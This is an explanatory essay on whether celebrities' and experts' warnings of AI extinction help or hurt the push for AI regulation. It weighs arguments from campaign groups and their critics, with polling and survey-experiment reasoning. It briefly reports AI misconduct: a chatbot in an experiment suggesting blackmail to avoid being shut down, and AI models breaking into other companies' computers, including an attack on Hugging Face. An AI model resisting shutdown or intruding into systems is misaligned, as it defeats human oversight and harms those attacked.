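# Do dramatic warnings of AI catastrophe from famous people help or hurt safety policy?

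## Famous warnings about AI catastrophe and how to judge their effect

In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Scientists, actors, senators and the heads of AI companies have since given versions of the same warning, that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Many of them want governments to act, but people who share that aim disagree about whether the warnings help. Some think it takes alarm to move voters and legislators. Others think apocalyptic talk from celebrities invites ridicule or ties AI safety to one political party.

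In this section, a *catastrophe message* is a claim that AI could kill or permanently disempower most of humanity. A *famous messenger* is a speaker known to the general public, with or without expertise in AI. The policy at stake is *AI oversight*, meaning binding public rules on advanced AI, such as safety standards, testing, incident reporting, pauses or bans. This excludes companies' voluntary promises.

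### The record, 2014 to 2026

People feared AI before it existed. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) cites the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans.

Musk gave the idea a celebrity's audience. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At MIT that October, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he called it probably "our biggest existential threat" and said there should be "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". He then compared developing AI to summoning a demon, as in the old stories where a man trusts his pentagram and holy water to control it. The comparison made the headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, and was still circulating in July 2026, when Afifi-Sabet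 (2026), *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, ran it as a quote of the day.

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the software he used to speak, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

In 2023 the warnings became collective. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100* (Kahn, 2023) reported that Musk and Wozniak signed in the letter's first days, and the number of signers later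 passed 31,000. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

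Hinton had left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He first put the chance of disaster at about 10%, then raised it a year later. In October 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 10% to 20%, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his Guardian interview.

The warnings then came from a more varied group. Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon both signed an October 2025 call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds (O'Brien, 2025). In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *'No Way to Stop It'* (2026) reported a new warning from Musk that humans would lose control of AI by 2036. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of leading AI companies; *If you don’t think AI can wipe out humanity* (Obeidallah, 2026) quotes the line "Stop building machines that humans cannot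 control."

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts and some of the replies, which began a wave of similar warnings from inside the industry. The most recent warning is again from Hinton. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. If a superintelligent AI saw people as an obstacle, he said, "It could easily get rid of us."

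### The speaker and the words

These people reach roughly the same conclusion, but an audience has very different reasons to believe them.

Matt Damon is the clearest example of a celebrity warning about AI without expertise in it. Two days after Coxon resigned, a photographer at Los Angeles airport asked him about the claim, and Damon called it "a big thing to worry about", according to TMZ's *Matt Damon Says A.I. is 'Big Thing to Worry About'* (2026). He brings a large audience and whatever goodwill it has for him.

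A famous scientist such as Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize in 2024, brings knowledge as well as fame, but his best-known number is not a measurement. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that it had no basis in science or research. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction but trying to convey that something extremely serious could happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. Hawking falls between Hinton and Damon because he was a great scientist, but in another field.

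Coxon was unknown to the public, but he had done three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic and had given up his job. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), vouched for him, replying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly and soon. Coxon was on CNN by the night after his resignation, so an unknown insider can become a famous messenger in about a day.

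Musk fits none of these descriptions well. He is an entrepreneur with his own AI company, and his politics have made him a *polarizing figure*, liked by supporters of one party and disliked by supporters of the other.

A *source cue* is information about who is speaking or who endorses a position. People use it as a shortcut when they lack the time or means to judge the argument itself. The vividness of a message is separate from its source. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat and its consequences, and it can be lurid or dry whoever delivers it. The 2023 extinction sentence describes the same threat as Musk's demon warning, but in dry language. Famous people also give warnings that don't mention extinction, and any effect of those warnings must come from something else. *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models* (Ray, 2026) reports that in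 October 2026 the actor warned that AI models are "being trained to hijack your intimacy" and asked people to worry about the companies' builders.

Listeners can discount a dramatic claim and still take the speaker seriously. In *'Really scary'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, says the 10% estimate then in the news "was a number thrown out for effect", but he takes Coxon seriously as "someone who's close to the frontier".

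Asking whether dramatic warnings from famous people work therefore combines two questions, one about the wording and one about the speaker. The historical record doesn't let us separate them, because each warning had a different speaker, different wording and different news around it that week. Coxon's posts might have spread because of the phrase "kill us all", because he had just quit, or because that summer's news had been full of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers.

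A third ingredient, which is easy to overlook, is *efficacy information*, meaning information that a remedy exists, that it works, and that the audience or its government can carry it out. Musk's 2014 answer had a little of it, in the remark about regulatory oversight. A headline that reads "No way to stop it" implies that no remedy exists.

### From attention to law

Several things have to happen before a warning changes a law. People have to notice it (attention), come to think the danger is more likely or more serious (perceived risk), and favor some rule to deal with it (policy support). The issue also has to rank high among the problems they want government to address (*salience*), which is separate from which side they take. Then somebody has to act politically, by voting on the issue, lobbying, holding a hearing or sponsoring a bill. Finally, a legislature has to pass a law.

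A warning can attract attention without changing what companies do. The clearest example is the 2023 pause letter, which drew enormous publicity and asked for something specific. Silicon Valley "did not heed" it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

Attention is the easiest link between a warning and policy to see, but the worst one for judging the warning's effect. Coxon's resignation post had nearly 160 million views within two days, according to Vennavally-Rao, but that count includes people who scrolled past, laughed at it or already agreed.

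Perceived risk may have been fairly high before most of these warnings appeared. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the issue, cited a poll in May 2023 in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. If most people already hold this view, another warning can do less to raise perceived risk, and the obstacle is probably at a later step, in turning concern into policy.

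Salience is where I would expect many warnings to stall, and the Toronto passers-by whom Vennavally-Rao interviewed show why.

One art student said that "there should be regulations on things like this", but she was already worried that AI threatened her career. A 21-year-old nearby talked first about AI taking jobs. A handful of interviews on one street can't show how common such views are, but they illustrate how a person can find an extinction warning scary, support regulation, and still vote based on another issue.

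Not every warning passes through all the links in order. Daley doubts the 10% figure but still wants governments "to start thinking seriously about regulation". Hinton took his case directly to lawmakers, attending an AI briefing for senators on 16 September 2026, according to a photo caption in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Musk's warning also reached a legislator without first shifting the polls. A week before the briefing, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told the daytime talk show *The View* that Musk once gave him odds of 10% to 20% that AI would wipe out humanity. Cruz's reaction, as reported in TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), was "Holy crap!!!"

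### What a survey experiment measures

Most of the direct evidence on these questions comes from *survey experiments*, which randomly assign respondents to see different messages so that researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the messages. One group might read a warning of AI catastrophe while a control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question, such as whether they support mandatory safety testing of advanced AI.

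Random assignment matters because people choose what they watch. People who watch a Hinton interview are probably more worried about AI than those who skip it, even before they watch. When chance decides who sees the message, the two groups start out alike on average.

Researchers usually report the result in percentage points. If 55% of the control group supports testing and 57.2% of the group that read the warning does, the effect is 2.2 points, or about two more supporters in every 100 people. The same change is a 4% rise in relative terms, which sounds bigger. To separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the wording, an experimenter can write a vivid and a sober version of one message, attribute each version to a famous speaker for some readers and an unknown one for others, and compare the four groups.

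Survey experiments are good at measuring how a warning affects perceived risk and policy support, but weak on the other steps by which it might affect policy. They can't show whether people would notice the warning on their own, because the survey puts it in front of them. Answers given a minute after reading it may also change within a week.

### Average support and the party gap

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's public is 40% Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents, and that a famous person's warning shifts support for AI oversight like this:

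| Group | Share of public | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| Republicans | 40% | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| Independents | 20% | 55% | 58% | +3 |
| Everyone | 100% | 55% | 57.2% | +2.2 |

The average change across all three groups, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = 2.4 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2 points. The warning helped by raising average support, but it also hurt by widening the gap between Democrats and Republicans from 10 points to 18. People on either side of an argument about this warning could therefore cite the same table.

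The Republican shift is an example of *backlash*, in which an audience moves away from the position a message argues for. The wider gap is an example of *party sorting*, in which people's views on an issue increasingly match their party or ideology. Sorting can happen without backlash. If Republicans had moved up by one point, the gap would still have grown by five. The effect on the gap also depends on where the parties started. If Republicans had started 10 points ahead of Democrats, the same three shifts would have narrowed the gap to two points.

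Which measure matters more depends on how a rule gets made. In a state referendum, 2.2 points could decide the outcome and the gap would hardly matter. In the United States Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a proposal that one party comes to see as the other's cause can fail despite majority support.

The change in the party gap is also much harder to measure than the average effect. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, chance can move the average effect by about 4.4 points in either direction, and the change in the party gap by nearly 10, because each group has only 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans. An experiment of that size would probably show no clear effect of the invented warning on either measure. With 4,000 people per group, the margins fall to about 2.2 and 5 points, which is small enough to detect the widening gap, but the Republicans' two-point drop would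 still be indistinguishable from chance.

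## The case that dramatic warnings from famous people help

Many people who defend blunt public warnings about AI work for groups that want governments to stop superintelligence development. The bluntest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI, a British non-profit, lobbies legislators and pays video makers. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, also pays video makers and collects signatures from famous people. These groups rely on four arguments, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

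### Fame buys attention

Voters can't demand rules against a danger they have never heard of, and they take in very little news on any given day. But they do listen to famous people, so a famous person's warning should create demand for AI oversight that a policy paper can't.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". In its report on its own results, ControlAI (2026) argues that countries won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence until legislators and voters understand the extinction risk. MIRI adds that politicians want to please their constituents, writing in its communications strategy that "the more the general public calls for regulation, the more likely that regulation becomes" (MIRI, 2024).

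For a decade, wealthy donors to the cause had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described the movement's shift toward a mass audience. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley had just finished training about a dozen experienced online creators, some of whom used to make videos about romance novels or climate change. For eight weeks they had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, a topic that included job losses as well as extinction.

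Everything on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One collaboration it paid for drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, a science channel run by the author and YouTube star Hank Green, drew 1.8 million.

The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a program for creators, and its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Creators must disclose the money, according to the institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, and since September 2026 the program has prioritized three topics, including losing control of advanced AI. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the institute also runs a campaign for AI regulation, which began in five states and could cost up to $8 million.

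Most of these creators are not famous in the full sense, since few people beyond their followers know them. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, covers AI mainly through work and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. The campaigns' view counts support the narrower claim that a familiar person brings the subject to people who would never have looked for it.

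ControlAI also tries to turn viewers into constituents who write to their lawmakers. By its own count, more than 30,000 people used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, warns of extinction, then proposes a ban on superintelligence and provides a button for taking action. That is efficacy information, and other groups see the need for it too. In *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the French group CeSIA lists "fear mongering & paralysis" among the risks of its plan to advise creators.

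The best objection to the attention argument is that ControlAI won most of its parliamentary support through direct contact with politicians. By May 2026, 125 members of the United Kingdom's parliaments had signed its statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, about three staff members achieved this mostly by contacting politicians cold and briefing them in person. Roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters then signed. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, at most 8% of the total. lgonza belongs to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, so the praise needs discounting, but the low estimate for the emails does not make ControlAI look good.

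ControlAI argues that briefings only start the process, and that governments will pass real restrictions once they have "public demand for action" behind them. A critic of ControlAI, commenting on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, inadvertently strengthens this argument by saying that a signature is weak evidence unless the signer makes AI takeover a core issue. Voters could give politicians a reason to make it one.

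lgonza's comparison with earlier British campaigns includes one in which this seems to have happened. In May 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law, with Thom Yorke, the singer of the band Radiohead. About 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament, the government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. This is a closer precedent than *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war, because the Big Ask asked for a particular law. But most of the British public already accepted that climate change was real, so Yorke only had to direct an existing concern.

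If the attention argument is right, people in places that see more warnings from famous people should come to rank AI risk higher among their problems than people in similar places that see fewer, and their legislators should get more letters and sponsor more bills about it. A campaign could test this by randomly choosing which districts see its paid videos. So far the signs on public concern are poor. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who promote AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships.

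### Candor in proportion to the danger

MIRI's main argument is about honesty, and it applies equally to unknown speakers. MIRI argues that people who believe superintelligent AI would kill everyone should say so. Listeners judge the danger partly by how a speaker behaves, and they will accept a drastic remedy only if they understand that the threat is drastic. Talking instead about a smaller, more respectable risk misleads them and loses their support for the remedy.

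MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it fears that ordinary bargaining would reduce any such law to ineffective compromises. Advisers had told its staff to stay within the *Overton window*, the range of opinions that a society treats as respectable at a given time. MIRI replied, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." It accepted that some people might discount it or stop inviting it in the short term.

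In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where the guests were encouraged to speak their minds. The strongest warning the other guests gave was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years. Soares concludes that many advocates water down a message politicians are ready to hear.

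His opponents point to SB 1047, a California bill that, as Soares describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of its drafters thinks it was slightly too controversial and a milder version might have survived. Soares thinks it was too mild to make sense. He notes that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance attacked AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, without addressing extinction. He argues that a bill that asks for annual reports to prevent everyone's death looks suspicious, and that "People can often tell when you're being fishy."

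Soares concedes that this episode can't settle the matter, because each side sees it as confirming its own view. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he also recalled, with a warning about hindsight, that he had expected his stronger version to be less likely to pass. He wanted it mainly for its effect on the conversation. The lower chance of passing is a real drawback for anyone who wants a modest law this year, but acceptable to someone who thinks modest laws are useless.

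Another danger of a blunt message is that opponents get to define it. *Defund the Police*, the slogan of some American activists in 2020, was supposed to make moderate police reforms look reasonable by comparison. According to *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, Republican strategists pinned the slogan on every Democrat, and the moderate reforms suffered by association. The essay still argues that people should usually say what they think is true, because nobody can predict how public opinion will react to a clever message. On that view, MIRI is right to speak plainly but wrong to expect that doing so will shatter the Overton window.

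MIRI's best evidence is the reception of its book. Soares and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The sample is small, but it shows that extreme claims don't always put serious people off. Soares and Yudkowsky also sent cold messages to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, but got few replies.

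The candor argument doesn't justify every dramatic warning. Soares uses "courage" to refer to a message's content, and he grants that an arrogant or overconfident tone can cause backlash. His argument supports using the word "extinction" but not necessarily Musk's demon metaphor. It also requires speakers to stick to their own estimates, so Hinton, who thinks survival is more likely than extinction, shouldn't sound as certain as the title of MIRI's book. The argument gives celebrities no special role. In 2024 MIRI said it was not trying to increase Yudkowsky's fame and would like to find another spokesperson.

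The argument from candor is also harder to apply to paid videos. Green, who made a sponsored video for ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other views seriously. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video that flopped about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Spartz chose the new word for the audience it would bring. Candor requires a fair picture, but people seeking fame and attention have an incentive to pick the most alarming accurate detail.

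Listeners also have to believe the speaker is candid. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can double as advertising for the technology's power. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, denied this in September 2026, writing that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Writers at Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do that once Anthropic's planned stock market listing brought in billions. An actor doesn't have this conflict of interest but also lacks inside knowledge. An insider who resigns, as Coxon did, is harder to dismiss.

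If MIRI is right, a blunt warning should move listeners further toward strong rules than a milder warning from the same speaker. MIRI's claim is mainly about legislators, so the harder test is whether legislators who hear the blunt version propose stronger laws than those who hear the milder one.

### Cover for people who already agree

Some scientists and politicians who fear AI keep quiet because they expect colleagues to find the fear eccentric. When a prominent person voices it, the others learn that they are not alone and can agree with less risk of seeming eccentric. The aim is to create *common knowledge*, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it.

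The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the 2023 sentence on extinction, says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement is partly meant to make this easier. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

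ControlAI built the same idea into the text that British politicians sign. The text opens by citing the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have called extinction risk a global priority, so a legislator can sign without claiming any expertise. According to lgonza, when the campaign began in December 2024, Ted Lieu of the US House of Representatives was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction. Luciana Berger, a former Labour member of Parliament who now sits in the House of Lords, has since become a public leader of the British campaign (Ahmed 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

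The rival explanation is that people changed their minds because AI got better, and the famous warnings merely came at the same time. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that opinion in Washington had shifted "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Defenders of the cover argument can point to the week Coxon resigned. AI didn't improve noticeably between his first post on Tuesday and Thursday, when Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had voiced similar fears. Anna Wang, an Anthropic employee who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". This is good evidence that one person speaking out can free others to do the same, but weaker evidence that the person has to be famous, because Coxon wasn't when he posted.

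The cover argument is harder to support in Congress. Soares reported in 2025, two years after the extinction statement, that several members had praised the book in private but none would yet endorse it in public. He treats this as a delay, but the members could equally fear donors or primary voters, and a scientist's signature offers little protection against either. If the cover argument is right, members who agree in private should speak publicly soon after a prominent warning, more often than in ordinary weeks, and should refer to the warning when they do. If they keep their praise private, something other than the fear of speaking alone is holding them back.

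### Names from both parties

The remaining argument is that voters judge a policy partly by who supports it. If all the well-known supporters of AI oversight come from one party, the other party's voters will see it as their opponents' cause. Famous supporters from both parties should prevent that. By this reasoning, even polarizing figures are useful if each is paired with one from the other side.

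The Future of Life Institute has deliberately sought support from across the political spectrum. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". He was describing supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers also include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The October 2025 call to ban superintelligence drew a similar mix of supporters, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, called "unprecedented and politically diverse".

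But such alliances may agree on very little. The declaration's priorities have titles such as "Keeping Humans In Charge", and many of the new allies don't share the movement's worst fears. A broad coalition behind a mild text doesn't show that a catastrophe message can keep both parties united. Audiences also rarely see the whole list of names. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, named Bannon but no Democratic politician, so a Democrat skimming it would have seen a cue to be suspicious.

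Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says money flowing into rival AI camps has already polarized the field, so some policymakers embrace AI safety while the Trump administration pushes back. Her organization endorsed the declaration.

Campaigners can reply that allies can vote together for different reasons, and there is some support for this in Britain. In March 2026 eleven members of Parliament from the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru parties sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. They included John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. The sponsors clearly had a catastrophe in mind. However, ControlAI had won them over largely through private meetings, where nobody has to react to a celebrity from the other side, and the House of Commons had not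 considered the amendment by May.

The argument holds in the United States only if a mixed list of names increases support among both Republicans and Democrats without widening the gap between them. The relevant comparison is with the same message signed only by scientists. If that message does as well in both parties, the polarizing figures add risk without adding support.

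## The case that they hurt

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, President Trump responded to the wave of warnings by calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax on social media (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He named himself the "Hoax Buster" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during a live interview at a technology conference and assured the crowd over Huang's speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

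Some people who want AI oversight had feared a reaction like this. The case against dramatic warnings contains four claims that people often treat as one. The first two are that listeners shut out talk of extinction, and that such talk takes attention from harms AI already causes. Both are about the message and would apply whoever delivered it. The other two are that audiences distrust the motives of people who warn about AI, and that a divisive messenger turns AI safety into one party's cause. These are about the speaker, so a campaign might fix them by finding someone else to give the same warning.

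### Listeners who shut the danger out

The fullest argument that people shut out extinction warnings comes from campaigners who think the danger is real. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to press for rules against catastrophic AI, but they think talking about extinction is a poor way to win them, for three psychological reasons.

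One argument that dramatic warnings hurt is that people avoid thoughts of their own death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and rejecting the message. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then makes most of them look for a reason to dismiss the warning. Campaigners may miss this because, unlike most people, they were drawn in by warnings of mortal danger.

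People also underestimate exponential growth, and even educated people who know about this bias guess too low. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that. Half the board takes about 4 billion grains, and the whole board takes about 18 quintillion. The case for acting quickly on AI depends on similar compounding, because AI that helps build better AI would speed up its own improvement. Someone who extends past progress in a straight line will find a fast takeover unrealistic.

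The third reason is that people engage most with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so audiences borrow their picture of one from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Those films make the danger easy to imagine, but their charismatic heroes and killer robots mean takeover starts to look like a matter for "superhero villains" instead of legislators. Trump's remark about robots relied on this picture. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay about a quite different danger, in which he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

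Trippenbach and colleagues grant that famous names attract attention, and they call the 2023 extinction statement the most successful effort of its kind at doing so. But Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The paper infers the psychology from research on other subjects and acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. Its own message test, in which extinction scored lowest of six themes, can't show why people disliked that theme. *The Day After* weakens the point about death, because the film also showed mass death and the paper agrees that it moved the public. The paper's explanation is that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If so, the thought of death doesn't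 by itself make people reject a warning, and the lack of a familiar example matters more. AI may now be gaining such examples. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Amodei cited the attack in his essay.

Polls are the best evidence against the claim that dramatic warnings make people dismiss the risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. This suggests that most people don't reject the idea, but someone can agree with it in a poll and still avoid the subject afterward.

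How much the public cares about AI has also changed. In the authors' June 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI (Gage, 2026). Because the question combined AI with data centers, it is unclear how many of those voters had extinction in mind.

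### Suspicion of the speaker's motives

The British science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and the claim that their creation might kill everyone flatters them. Journalists don't know how to challenge it. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball says in an earlier piece, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

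Like Serazio, other critics suspect that the warnings serve as a sales pitch. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, calls them "criti-hype". He lists failed predictions by technology leaders, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and thinks that after enough of these, citizens no longer know what to believe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts that many insiders sincerely fear extinction. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of such talk has made the companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" each time.

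People on both the right and the left share this suspicion. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". On the left, Talking Points Memo raised the same doubt in an article titled *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*

Warnings from company heads are the most open to doubt. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but both men went on running companies that build the technology. To take their warnings as sincere, a listener has to believe that they keep building something they think could escape control.

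In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, offers the most thorough defense of the speakers. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power at 10% or more. He also shows that Amodei was debating the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Stocks also slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay at the prospect of slower AI construction, which supports Alexander's view that such warnings are not advertising.

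Alexander counts Hinton as independent of the big companies, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so the example is weaker than Alexander suggests. More importantly, Alexander defends the speakers' sincerity, but the effect on policy depends on whether the public believes they are sincere, and few listeners will look up a debate from 2013.

Campaigns could rely on speakers who have nothing to sell, but even they attract ridicule. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode nevertheless introduced him as someone who had worked at Anthropic "for all of four months", and put "AI researcher" in quotation marks. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, pointed out that such descriptions ignore Coxon's years at OpenAI.

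Distrust of the speaker doesn't have to reduce support for AI oversight. Someone who thinks AI companies lie for profit may want stricter rules for them, though those rules would probably address something other than extinction.

### Less attention for present harms

Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so attention to extinction might reduce attention to job losses, fraud or harm to children. Bode thinks doomsday coverage hides the fact that American regulators no longer function. Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, says raising the threat is laudable but wants more energy to go into overseeing AI companies.

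Some critics worry more about neglected laws than neglected harms. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote in September 2026 that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. She didn't want talk of new legal regimes to distract from enforcing existing law. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026), who opposes sweeping AI legislation, uses this part of her argument to treat her as an ally of Trump, who said existing law was enough. But Lind also quotes her next point: "We can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws."

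Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns are missing an opportunity to build on common worries about AI. In their five-country survey, 57% of people worried about AI's effect on jobs, and 52% of parents worried about their children making friends with an AI. They think campaigns should start with these concerns and use them to win safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. They concede that such a campaign could stall after winning something minor, such as parental controls for chatbots.

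This complaint fits badly with the claim that people ignore extinction warnings, since a warning can't distract people who ignore it. Both could be true only of different groups, for example if journalists and legislators focused on extinction while voters ignored it.

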